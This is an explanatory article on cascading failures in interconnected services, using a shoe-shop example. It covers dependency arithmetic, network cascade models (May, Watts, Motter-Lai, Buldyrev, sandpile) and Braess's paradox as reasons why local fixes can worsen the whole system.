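# Cascading Failure in Interconnected Services and Why Local Fixes Can Make the Whole System Worse

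## What a service ecosystem is and how one failure reaches others

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence in which one failure causes others, which cause more. Researchers have used the idea to study the 2003 blackout in Italy and the "flash crash" of the US stock market on 6 May 2010, according to Quanta Magazine's *Treading Softly in a Connected World*. Cascades also happen in computing. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 began in gateway servers for email and, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), disrupted the services that depended on them. People who work on cascades want to know how such faults spread and why a local fix, meaning a change that improves one service by that service's own measure, sometimes makes the connected whole worse.

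### An online shop and its suppliers

A service is a component that does a task for others on request. Software, an organisation, or an AI system may run it, and some researchers have proposed organising advanced AI in general as a collection of such services. A dependency exists when one service relies on another to work. AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, distinguishes hard dependencies, which a service cannot function without, from soft ones, which it can do without for a time.

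The owner of an online shoe shop might write its web pages and buy every other service from suppliers. A login company checks who the customer is, a payment company charges the card, an inventory company keeps count of the shoes in the warehouse, a hosting company rents out the computers that run the shop's pages, and an AI company supplies an assistant to answer customers' questions. The suppliers also depend on one another. The login and inventory companies rent their machines from the same hosting company as the shop. The payment company has its own machines, but it asks the login company to confirm each buyer before it charges a card. The assistant looks up the inventory count whenever a customer asks about an order. Only the assistant is a soft dependency, since people can buy shoes without it.

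A service ecosystem is a large group of services that depend on one another, usually have different owners, and have no single designer. Real ones are larger than the shop's. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) points out that a cloud-hosted service such as Netflix or Snapchat can depend on dozens of underlying systems, some of which depend on each other. The lack of a designer matters as much as the size. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* describes systems whose parts have their own goals and whose operators make decisions with limited information about the state of the other parts. The shoe seller, for example, may not know that login and stock depend on the same provider.

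### Three routes to a wide failure

In a cascade, a failure spreads along the dependencies. Suppose the login company's software crashes. The payment company can no longer confirm buyers, so it declines their cards. The stock company has already set shoes aside for those unpaid orders, so its count of available pairs falls to zero, and the shop lists the shoes as sold out while the warehouse is full. Neither the payment service nor the stock service has malfunctioned. *Controlling Cascading Failure*, a work on infrastructure, distinguishes the direct effects of an outage, which planners can often estimate, from indirect effects like these, in which other systems deliver less than usual even though they still work.

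A common-cause failure looks like a cascade from outside because several services stop at about the same time. But they fail because they share a component, supplier, design or error, and none of them brings down the next. When the hosting company loses power, the shop's pages, the login service and the stock service all go down at once. Nuclear engineers have long treated such events as a separate category. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) helps maintain a database of them. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001) gives the physical example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same road bridge. Traffic on the bridge doesn't affect the electricity or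 the data, but damage to the bridge disrupts all three.

The boundary between these two routes depends partly on what one counts as a service. The hosting company's power cut is the first step of a cascade if the company counts as a service, and a common cause if only login and stock do. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If the payment company could confirm buyers another way, a login crash would no longer stop payments. Rearranging the links between login and stock doesn't help when one power cut shuts down both.

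The remaining route is a feedback loop, in which responses to a fault make the fault worse. A single overloaded service is enough to start one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, gives an example with automatic retries. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100, one per cent too many, and rejects the extra 100. A second later, the callers' software retries those 100 on top of the new requests, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The second after that, it rejects 300.

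In the shop, the overloaded server belongs to the stock company. The shop's software retries, impatient customers reload the page, and others ask the AI assistant where their shoes are, which prompts the assistant to query the stock service again. Human repairs can also feed back into the failure. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, repeats a conjecture drawn from reading accounts of major incidents, that manual interventions to deal with minor incidents commonly contribute to major ones. Hochstein offers no count of cases to support it.

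Sources define cascading failure differently. Google defines it as a failure that grows over time through positive feedback. The infrastructure researchers quoted in CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* require only that a disruption in one infrastructure cause a component to fail in a second infrastructure, which is then disrupted too. By the researchers' definition, the login crash is a cascading failure, but the stock company's retry storm is not, at least until it spreads.

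### The arithmetic of a chain

If a service needs several others at once, and their failures are independent, its best possible availability (the share of time it is up) is the product of theirs:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

A chain of thirty services, each up 99.9% of the time, has availability A = 0.999³⁰, or about 0.970. Each service alone is down for just under nine hours a year, but the chain is down for about 259 hours, or nearly eleven days. The shoe shop has four hard dependencies, which at 99.9% each cause about 35 hours of downtime a year. If it refused orders whenever the AI assistant was offline, that would rise to about 44 hours.

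*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule of thumb that follows from this: a critical dependency, one whose malfunction causes a malfunction in the service that uses it, should have "one additional 9". A service that aims for 99.99% should rely on others that reach 99.999%. The paper also counts a shared dependency only once, so the hosting company enters the product once even though the shop, login and stock all depend on it. The product is a rough guide at best. AWS notes that a workload built on two or three services that each promise 99.99% can still reach 99.99% or better, because suppliers often exceed what they promise.

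The formula assumes that services fail independently, and the effect of dropping that assumption depends on how the services connect. In a chain, dropping it can raise average uptime but hardly lower it. If all thirty services always failed at the same moments, the chain would be up 99.9% of the time, better than the formula predicts, because the downtime would fall in fewer hours. If their failures never overlapped, the chain would be up 97.0% of the time, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

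Backup reverses this. Treynor and colleagues consider data stored in three copies, each available 99.9% of the time. If the copies fail independently, all three are missing for only one part in a billion, or about three hundredths of a second a year. But Treynor and colleagues note that "the correlation is never zero." If one failure in twenty comes from something all three copies share, such as a network fault or a faulty update, the data are missing for about 26 minutes a year. That is still far better than the nine hours for a single copy, but it is some 50,000 times longer than if the copies failed independently, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

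Software gives an unusually clean test of how far from zero the correlation between failures is, because researchers can run many separately written programs on identical inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million random cases. Most of the programs were reliable, with six never failing and 23 passing more than 99.9% of the tests, but some inputs made eight programs fail at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, estimates that two or more programs should have failed by chance on about 127 inputs, but the actual number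 was 1,255.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They admitted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from several vendors, and found 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous, so using a different author gave little protection. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have had well under one failure, because the 115 expected coincidences would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of programs.

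Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three and five programs voting together achieved 0.43 and 0.44 of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and groups built from one model achieved less than 0.3. These experiments measured wrong answers from short programs, so the numbers do not apply to outages of running services. They do suggest that a second support assistant would help the shoe shop more if it ran on a different model, but even then it would help less than the shop would calculate by multiplying the two error rates.

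Load can also make failures dependent on each other. The stock company's 99.9% figure describes its service under ordinary traffic, so it doesn't predict how the service will perform in the minute after another stock service fails and all of that service's customers switch over.

### Coupling, headroom and the uses of connection

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one service affects another. The shop's coupling to the payment company is tight, because a customer whose card does not go through within seconds gives up. Its coupling to the stock company could be looser, because the shop could sell from an hour-old copy of the stock count and apologize to the few customers whose orders it could not fill. Headroom is the difference between a service's current load and the most it can carry. Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed or failing component to a working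 one.

An example in Google's handbook combines all of these. Cluster A, a group of servers, handles 1,000 requests a second, and cluster B handles 200. B fails, and failover sends its traffic to A, which cannot handle 1,200. A's servers run short of resources and begin to crash, so A serves fewer requests than it did before B failed. Without failover, only B's users would have lost service. If A had had room for another 200 requests a second, failover would have kept the service running for everyone.

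The shop still has good reason to keep its links rather than do everything itself. Connection lets each firm specialise. A login company that does nothing else can repair a security hole once for all its customers, and few shoe sellers could do that work as well. Connection also lets services share capacity and back one another up. Google describes clusters that each fail above 5,000 requests a second, with peak traffic of 19,000. Four clusters can carry the peak, and six can carry it with any two out of action. If four separate owners each had a quarter of that traffic and wanted the same protection, each would need three clusters, for a total of twelve. Sharing reduces the number needed only because the clusters can take over each other's work, and that same ability let B's traffic bring down A.

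Isolation therefore has a drawback. Treynor and colleagues observe that if a company separates its Australian servers from its North American ones, an overload in Australia cannot spread, but Australia can no longer borrow spare capacity from North America. Some systems get both benefits by connecting in normal times and separating in a crisis. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, operators restored most of the power grid within two days. Research by the engineer Leonardo Dueñas-Osorio, reported in Quanta Magazine, suggests that the recovery was quick because the power stations immediately disconnected from the partly failed central telecommunications system that normally controlled them and ran under local control. In the same article, the complex-systems theorist Raissa D'Souza hopes for a "sweet spot" where connected networks deliver their benefits without overwhelming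 risk.

### Three meanings of "worse"

Treynor and colleagues list three ways to make a service more reliable, which are fewer outages, narrower outages and faster recovery. A fix can improve one of these and worsen another, so "the fix made things worse" is ambiguous. Suppose the stock company serves a hundred shops like the shoe shop, and each loses ten scattered hours of trade a year, or 1,000 shop-hours in all.

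In the plainest sense, a system gets worse when its total expected harm rises. For example, if every shop adds automatic retries, each shop avoids two of the ten hours it was losing, but the extra traffic overloads the stock company on busy days and causes each shop to lose five more. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,300 shop-hours.

Alternatively, frequent small failures may give way to rare large ones. Each shop starts to sell from a saved copy of the stock count, and the scattered outages disappear. The stock company's traffic falls, so it rents fewer machines. The saved copies are now what Treynor and colleagues call a capacity cache, a store of ready answers without which the service behind it cannot handle the load. Once in ten years the copies all expire together, and the hundred shops are down for a hundred hours. Averaged over the decade, the loss is still 1,000 shop-hours a year.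 This is worse if harm grows faster than hours of downtime. It probably does, since a shop that survives ten hours down may not survive a hundred in a row, and customers cannot go to a rival that is also closed. The change is also hard to detect, because five years of records would most likely show only an improvement. If the stock company had kept its machines, the saved copies could have helped everybody.

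Or the harm may move to someone else. The shoe shop alone adds aggressive retries, and its requests crowd out those of the other 99 shops. It records an 80% cut in downtime, from ten hours to two. The other shops lose those eight hours between them, about five minutes each over the year. The total has not changed, and none of the 99 is likely to notice.

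## Mathematical models of how failures spread through connected systems

A person can work out by hand how one failure affects a few connected services, but not thousands. Multiplying the services' availabilities doesn't help much, because that leaves out load and feedback. Researchers from ecology, sociology and physics have instead studied simplified networks, in which a node stands for a service, a species or a power station, and a link stands for an effect of one node on another. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Most of these models have a critical point, the level of damage, load or connection at which failures stop dying out and start to spread widely. Whether extra links make a system safer in these models depends mainly on what the links are assumed to carry.

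### Stable parts, unstable whole

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, challenged a common belief among ecologists, that communities with many species and many links were steadier than simple ones. May imagined S parts, each of which would return to its normal level by itself after a disturbance, and then linked them at random. Each part affects any other with probability C. The effect is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical strength is σ (strictly, the standard deviation of the strengths). Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate May's result for large systems: the probability of stability is close to zero when

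σ√(SC) > 1

Below 1, a large system is almost certainly stable.

In the formula, each part is affected by about SC others. Because those effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of their number, as σ√(SC). The 1 on the right is the rate at which a part corrects itself. Once the total exceeds this rate, some disturbance involving many parts will grow instead of fading. The proof uses eigenvalues, which are the rates at which each basic pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. Without links they all equal −1, so every pattern shrinks. Links scatter them over a disc of radius σ√(SC) around −1, and the system becomes unstable when the edge of the disc passes zero.

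Suppose that one in ten of the possible links exists (C = 0.1) and that σ = 0.3. With 100 parts, σ√(SC) is 0.95 and the system is stable. With 150 parts it is 1.16 and the system is unstable. The largest stable system has 111 parts. The individual parts are no worse and the links no stronger in the larger system, and all 150 parts would pass if tested one at a time. Stability also depends on how the links are arranged. May pointed out that randomly linked 12-species communities with 15% of the possible links are almost never stable, whereas about 35% are stable if the links all fall within three separate groups of four.

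Allesina and Tang studied how the limit on σ√(SC) depends on the kind of link. More rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so the two effects between predator and prey have opposite signs. If every link is like that and the strengths follow a bell curve, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the two effects in each pair always have the same sign, it falls to about 0.61. By these formulas, the system in the example could grow to 841 parts with opposite signs, but to only 41 with matching signs.

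Two linked services can affect each other in opposite directions or in the same direction. If a shop sends fewer requests when its stock service slows down, the signs are opposite, because the shop's traffic raises the stock service's load and that load lowers the shop's traffic. If the shop retries instead, each side's load raises the other's. Allesina and Tang also treat the case in which every effect is positive. The effects then don't cancel, and the danger grows in proportion to SC instead of its square root. Outages probably resemble this case more than May's, since trouble in one service seldom helps the services around it.

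Tropical forests and coral reefs persist despite their complexity, as Jacquet (2016) notes, and the Allesina Lab website describes a fierce debate over May's result that continues today. May's theorem is correct, but it describes systems whose links are drawn at random, and neither ecosystems nor networks of services form that way. It also covers only small disturbances around a steady state, and Allesina and Tang acknowledge that natural systems probably operate far from one. Instability means only that the system leaves its present state, after which it might collapse or settle into a mild oscillation.

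Another difficulty with services is that the strength of a link between them is rarely constant. The load on a stock company hardly affects a shop that depends on it while the stock company has spare capacity, but affects the shop severely once that capacity runs out. May's condition is therefore best taken as proof that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe, and it would be rash to use it to calculate how many services are too many.

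### Failing because the neighbours failed

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each node has one of two states, which here represent working and failed. A node fails once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed. Watts had in mind people who copy one another's choices of films or technologies, but also offered the model as a description of infrastructure failures.

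Imagine that a single node fails somewhere in a very large network. Each of its neighbours now has one failed neighbour out of k, so it fails only if 1/k is at least φ, or in other words if it has no more than 1/φ neighbours. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable. A single failure can spread widely only if the vulnerable nodes are joined to one another in a cluster that reaches across a sizeable part of the network. Whether they are depends on the average number of further failures that each failure causes among vulnerable nodes:

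κ = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1)pₖ

Here z is the mean degree, pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, and the sum runs over vulnerable nodes only. The factor k appears because nodes with more links are easier to reach, and the factor k − 1 because a failed node can pass the failure along its other k − 1 links. The failures die out if κ is below 1 and may spread if it is above 1.

Suppose links are placed at random and a node fails once one fifth of its neighbours have failed (φ = 1/5), so a single failure can bring down any node with up to five neighbours. Then κ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is 0.50 at a mean degree of 0.5, 1.94 at a mean degree of 3, and 0.34 at a mean degree of 8. The sparse network is in disconnected pieces, so a failure soon runs out of neighbours. In the dense network, a typical node has so many working neighbours that one failure among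 them makes little difference. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) explains that wide cascades can occur only when the mean degree is between two critical points.

Cascades behave differently near the two critical points. When the network is only just connected, cascades come in all sizes, though most are small, and the best-connected nodes are by far the most likely to start a large one. Near the other critical point, where the network is dense, Watts found that nearly every failure stops immediately, but a rare one spreads to almost the whole network, and well-connected nodes are no longer especially likely to start it. An operator of such a system could therefore see only small failures for years while the risk of a near-total one remained.

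Watts checked the theory with networks of 10,000 nodes, and the predicted boundaries were close to the simulated ones but not identical. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) attributes a discrepancy of this kind to nodes that have two failed neighbours at once. Neither failure alone would make the node fail, but together they do, and the cascade spreads into a part of the network that is safe according to the theory. Service ecosystems are finite and their members often share suppliers, so they probably have many nodes where failures can combine in this way.

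Extra links protect a system in this way only under the rule that a node responds to the fraction of its neighbours that have failed. Diseases don't spread by this rule, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) contrasts the two cases. More contacts always make an epidemic easier to start, while in Watts's model they eventually make a cascade harder to start. The fraction rule suits a shop with eight interchangeable payment companies, because losing one hardly affects it, but it doesn't suit hard dependencies such as the login company, each of which gives the shop one more way to fail.

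Real ecosystems contain both kinds. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) models this mixture by letting the threshold φ vary from node to node. It holds the average threshold fixed and varies an exponent, α. The share of nodes with a threshold below some small x is proportional to xᵅ, so a low α means many fragile nodes. In randomly linked networks with a high mean degree z, κ is then proportional to z¹⁻ᵅ. Quadrupling the number of links per node doubles κ if α is 0.5 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. At α = 1 the two effects cancel and κ settles at a constant.

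Two systems with the same average tolerance can respond in opposite ways to added connections, depending on how many very fragile members they have. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal note that κ > 1 shows only that a wide cascade is possible, not how likely or how large it would be. They also assign thresholds without regard to degree, which would be wrong wherever the busiest services are also the best protected.

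### Load that has to go somewhere

Nodes in Watts's model have no load or capacity, so a failure never gives the survivors more work. In a system where ten servers share work equally and each runs at 85% of capacity, one failure raises the load on the other nine to 94%. A second failure raises it to 106% on the remaining eight. When one of those crashes, the load on the other seven rises to 121%, and they soon fail too. In general, n servers that each run at a fraction u of capacity can survive the loss of m servers if nu/(n − m) is no more than 1. At 80%, the same ten servers can survive two failures, with no capacity to spare. Raising the load from 80% to 85% to save money therefore makes no visible difference until two servers fail.

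Servers in a group can share work evenly. In a network, the extra load goes wherever the alternative routes lead. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this in 2002. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Each node's capacity is its normal load L plus a fixed proportion of headroom, h:

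capacity = (1 + h) × L

Motter and Lai removed one node, then repeatedly recalculated all the paths and removed every node whose new load exceeded its capacity, until no overloads were left. Headroom, h, is a node's spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load, so the ten servers at 85% have an h of about 0.18. With h = 0.2, in networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few hubs have very many links, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with h = 1, which gives each node twice the capacity it normally needs, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than a fifth. Removing a random node usually did almost nothing. Networks in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascades with h as low as 0.05, while hub-dominated networks with the same h and about the same average number of links per node shrank to less than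 a tenth of their size.

The headroom rule explains much of this. If h is 0.2, a hub that carries 10,000 paths has room for 2,000 more, while a node that carries 100 has room for 20. When the hub fails, its 10,000 paths must go through nodes that each have very little room. Each owner has followed the same sensible-looking policy of a 20% margin over normal load, but the largest margin is on the hub, so it is lost when the hub fails.

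A fault can also cause overloads far away. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the Motter–Lai rule to the British high-voltage grid, and in its example the failure of a single line overloads distant lines. An operator who checked only the neighbouring lines would have missed these overloads.

The model probably exaggerates how far failures spread, because its traffic always takes the shortest path, even if that path is congested, and a failed node never comes back. Real systems can send work by a slower route or refuse some of it. However, the model has no retries, so total traffic never rises during a failure, whereas it did in Google's example of an overloaded server. Motter and Lai also ran their model on a map of the western United States power grid and found that removing one heavily loaded node could cut the largest connected part to less than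 half its size, even when h was 1. The real grid sometimes loses important nodes without losing half of itself, which suggests that operators' responses or the physics of electricity make a considerable difference.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), motivated by the 2003 Italian blackout. In their model, networks A and B have equal numbers of nodes, and each node in A is paired with one node in B. If either node in a pair stops, the other stops too. A node also works only while it belongs to its network's giant component, the one connected cluster that still spans the network. Nodes in smaller fragments stop even if they are undamaged.

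Suppose both networks have randomly placed links and a mean degree of 4, and an accident removes half of A's nodes. Their partners in B stop as well. Having lost many links, the rest of A splits into one large cluster, which holds 40% of the original nodes, and many fragments. The fragments stop, and so do their partners in B. Because B has different links, its remaining nodes also split, and the largest cluster holds only 25% of the original nodes. The rest of B stops, along with its partners in A. A's largest cluster then shrinks to 13%, and after the next round B has too few links left to form a large cluster. Without its dependence on B, A would have kept its 40% cluster.

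The table applies the formulas that Buldyrev and colleagues derived for each stage to this accident and to a smaller one.

| Share of node pairs still working | 35% of A removed | 50% of A removed |
|---|---|---|
| After the accident | 65% | 50% |
| After A breaks up | 59% | 40% |
| After B breaks up | 51% | 25% |
| After A breaks up again | 48% | 13% |
| After B breaks up again | 47% | 0% |
| At the end | 46% | 0% |

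A single random network breaks up when the share of nodes surviving the initial loss falls to 1/z, where z is again the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4, that happens after it loses 75% of its nodes. The pair collapses when the share falls to 2.4554/z, or 0.614, a loss of about 39%. The single network also fails more gradually. After a loss of 70%, 9% of its original nodes still hold together, and that share shrinks smoothly to zero as the loss approaches 75%. In the pair, if A loses 38% of its nodes, about 37% of the pairs survive the cascade, but if it loses 39%, none do. The final outcome of smaller accidents would not show how close the pair was to collapse, though the cascade takes more and more rounds to finish as the initial loss nears the threshold. Physicists have since tested this kind of abrupt breakdown in the laboratory.

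These figures are exact only for infinitely large networks. Simulations by Buldyrev and colleagues with up to 64,000 nodes match them, but whether a finite pair of networks survives near the critical point depends on chance.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which protect a single network from random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. In a single network whose degrees vary widely, a few hubs hold the network together, and a random failure is unlikely to hit one of them. In a pair, however, a hub in A may depend on a node in B that has only one or two links. When B breaks up, that node is easily cut off, and the hub fails too. For the same average degree, a wider spread also means more nodes with few links, which are the first to be cut off. In simulations with 50,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, the networks with the widest spread collapsed after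 the smallest losses. An engineer who strengthened the communication network as if it stood alone could therefore weaken the pair.

These results depend on the requirement that a working node belong to the giant component. The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) traces this requirement to percolation theory, the study of when a damaged network falls apart, which assumes that a system must be connected from end to end to work properly. That assumption holds for a telephone system whose customers want to reach anyone, but not for a power station that has its own fuel and its own town to supply. The model would count all the Chilean power stations that ran under local control after the 2010 earthquake as failed.

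### When more connection lowers the risk

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a link between networks can only spread failure. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models links that can also help, by carrying load away from an overloaded node. Load lands on random nodes one grain at a time, like sand on a pile. A node with three links can hold two grains. When a third arrives, the node topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A few grains are lost along the way, so load doesn't build up indefinitely.

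"Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks" simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other. When p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, or some 150 connecting links, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed load that would otherwise have kept circulating. Beyond that level the chance rose again, partly because load returned from the other network and partly because that network's own cascades spread across the links.

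A p of 0.075 is the best level for limiting the largest cascades in one network, but not for limiting the largest joint cascades across both, which grew as links between the networks were added. Most of the growth came from extra capacity. In this model a node with one more link can hold one more grain, so more load accumulates before a cascade releases it. When Brummitt and colleagues converted existing links into links between the networks instead of adding new ones, the largest joint cascades hardly grew. The best level also depends on which cascades an owner wants to avoid. An isolated network has the fewest small cascades, but in this model suppressing the small ones makes the largest ones more frequent.

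No single level of interconnection, p, is best for two networks with different capacities. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best at a p of about 0.05 and the larger at about 0.3.

The sandpile model's most questionable assumption is that load always rises until the network reaches its critical point, where each toppling causes one more on average, and that the network stays there. Some real systems do drift toward this point, like the stock company that gave up machines when its traffic fell. But the model doesn't fit a system whose operator holds load well below capacity and leaves the margin unused. In such a system, the trade-off between one network and the pair might be much weaker.

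Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the effect of coupling on a model closer to a real grid, the Polish power system with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They built a communication network by copying the grid and rewiring 10% of the links. They then removed 5% of the power nodes at random and varied the share of power nodes connected to the communication network, under four sets of rules.

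In the version with rules like those of Buldyrev and colleagues, each extra connection made the system weaker, so the best design had none. In the other three versions, electricity flow approximately followed physical laws, and the communication network carried measurements to a control centre, which could order quick cuts in supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines. When the communication nodes had perfect backup power, more connections made the grid steadily more robust. The same happened when a communication node failed with a probability equal to the share of local demand that the grid had dropped. In the most pessimistic version, generators and customers at a node went down immediately whenever the communication node did, and more connections again made the system weaker.

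Korkali and colleagues consider that last version unrealistic, since engineers try to prevent this. The comparison is more useful than any one of the four curves because it shows that the disagreement depends on two checkable facts about a given system, namely whether the connection helps stop a cascade and whether losing it brings down the service that uses it. The second is again the distinction between hard and soft dependencies. If the shop's AI assistant warns the owner that the stock count looks wrong, connecting it to more of the shop's systems helps, provided those systems can keep working without it.

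In the Polish grid, the best level of coupling was always either none or the maximum, whereas Brummitt and colleagues found that an intermediate level was best. The two papers measured different things and used different kinds of links, so neither refutes the other. But together they offer little support for a general rule that moderate connection is best.

### What the shape of a network leaves out

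Many studies of infrastructure model only the nodes and links of a network and ignore what flows through it. According to *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013), they do this because such models need far less data than physical ones, and because the most accurate physical models take too much computing to simulate many accidents in a large system. The simpler models might still be good enough if they identified the same weak spots as the physical ones.

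Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested two map-based measures of damage on 40 areas of the eastern United States power grid, with 29,261 nodes in all. They removed up to ten nodes from each area, either at random or by choosing the most important by some criterion, and compared the two measures with the size of the blackout in a simulation that included power flow. One of the measures, connectivity loss, counts how many generators a typical node can no longer reach.

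On average, the measures all showed more damage from well-chosen attacks than from random failures, but they agreed poorly on individual accidents. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48 over all the simulations, and ranged from 0.14 to 0.62 depending on how the failed nodes were chosen. Connectivity loss gave only a rough lower limit on blackout size, and many accidents that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. When a node fails, electricity spreads over all the parallel paths at once and may overload a distant line, whereas in many network models the load shifts to the failed node's nearest neighbours.

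The choice of model also changed the advice on which substations to protect, and a security budget based on an earlier study of network shape would have gone to the wrong ones. That study argued that attacks on nodes with little traffic could cause disproportionately large failures, and it attracted attention from government and the press. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing the ten nodes with the least traffic blacked out 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten with the most traffic.

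This evidence only compares one model with another. Hines and colleagues used a linear approximation of power flow and a simple rule for disconnecting overloaded lines, and they did not check the simulated blackouts against recorded ones. They say their conclusions hold if their simulation gives results similar to those of an ideal one. Network shape still carries some information. Korkali and colleagues ranked five types of network by robustness, once under a simple contagion rule like Watts's and once under their power-flow model, and got nearly the same order. Network-shape models may therefore be a fair way to compare broad designs, though they are a poor way to choose which service to reinforce next.

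Network models are better at disproving general claims than at predicting what a particular ecosystem will do. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. May's model shows that stable parts don't guarantee a stable whole, and Buldyrev's shows that hubs don't always make networks tougher. Prediction is harder because the numerical thresholds change with the model's rules, and studies define collapse differently. Artime and colleagues point out that researchers disagree on how to measure a network's health, and that studies have counted a system as broken when its largest connected part falls to 1%, 10%, 18% or 80% of its original size. The 1% threshold would be too low for a cloud provider, which would treat the loss of a fifth of its services as a failure.

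The formulas of Watts and of Buldyrev and colleagues describe the average behaviour of all random networks with a given spread of degrees. Artime and colleagues describe newer calculations, called message-passing methods, which start from the links of one particular network and often predict its breaking point better. These methods require a map of the links. A power company can usually draw one for its own grid, but no single owner in a service ecosystem, including the shoe seller, can draw one for the whole ecosystem.

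## Why improving one part can worsen the whole

Service owners who cannot see the whole ecosystem still have to choose what to repair, and they usually pick whatever improves their own service. In 1971 the engineer Jay Forrester, who simulated factories and cities on computers, argued that this habit often backfires in systems with many feedback loops. In such systems the cause of a problem often lies in another part or far back in time, but people look for it near the symptoms. A fix aimed at the symptoms may help for a while and then make matters worse.

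Forrester's best-known case was a simulated city. A programme of cheap housing took up land that businesses could have used and attracted more people looking for work, so the city ended up with fewer jobs and more poverty. Critics objected that Forrester had little data behind the model and had left out the suburbs and other cities. The results did not include people who moved away, so a policy that drove poor residents out counted as a success. If the critics are right, Forrester made the mistake he was warning about, because he judged one part of a larger system by that part's own measure.

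An owner also can't use the general claim to tell a harmful fix from a helpful one. Five narrower mechanisms are more useful because each occurs only under specific conditions that someone can check.

### A shortcut that slows every driver

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, some through town A and the rest through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers choose the faster route, so they split evenly, and each takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

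The towns then open a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in 40 minutes. Even if all 4,000 drivers take the narrow road out of Start, it takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the wide road, so everyone prefers it. The same comparison applies to the second half of the trip, so everyone ends up on both narrow roads and takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

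Traffic researchers call this outcome a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching alone. A dispatcher who assigned the routes could reduce the average trip to 64.7 minutes at best, by sending only 500 drivers through the shortcut. But those 500 would take 45 minutes while the other 3,500 took 67.5, so many drivers would want to break the plan. The shortcut saves an average of about twenty seconds per driver if they follow the plan, but adds fifteen minutes to every trip if they choose their own routes.

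The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the paradox in German in 1968, and *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) made it available in English. In Braess's own example, a new link raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92 when there are six units of traffic. With two units, the link cuts the time from 61 to 52, and with twenty, nobody uses it.

The 4,000 drivers also fall in a middle range where the shortcut does harm. With 2,000 drivers, the shortcut, which takes no time to drive, cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. It starts to do harm above 3,000 drivers and does the most at 4,500, when it lengthens the trip from 67.5 minutes to 90. Above 9,000, drivers stop using it. Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, also give the exact conditions the roads must meet for the shortcut to do harm. Roughly, the roads that the shortcut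 joins must be more sensitive to congestion than the roads it lets drivers avoid, and the shortcut must save enough time when the roads are empty.

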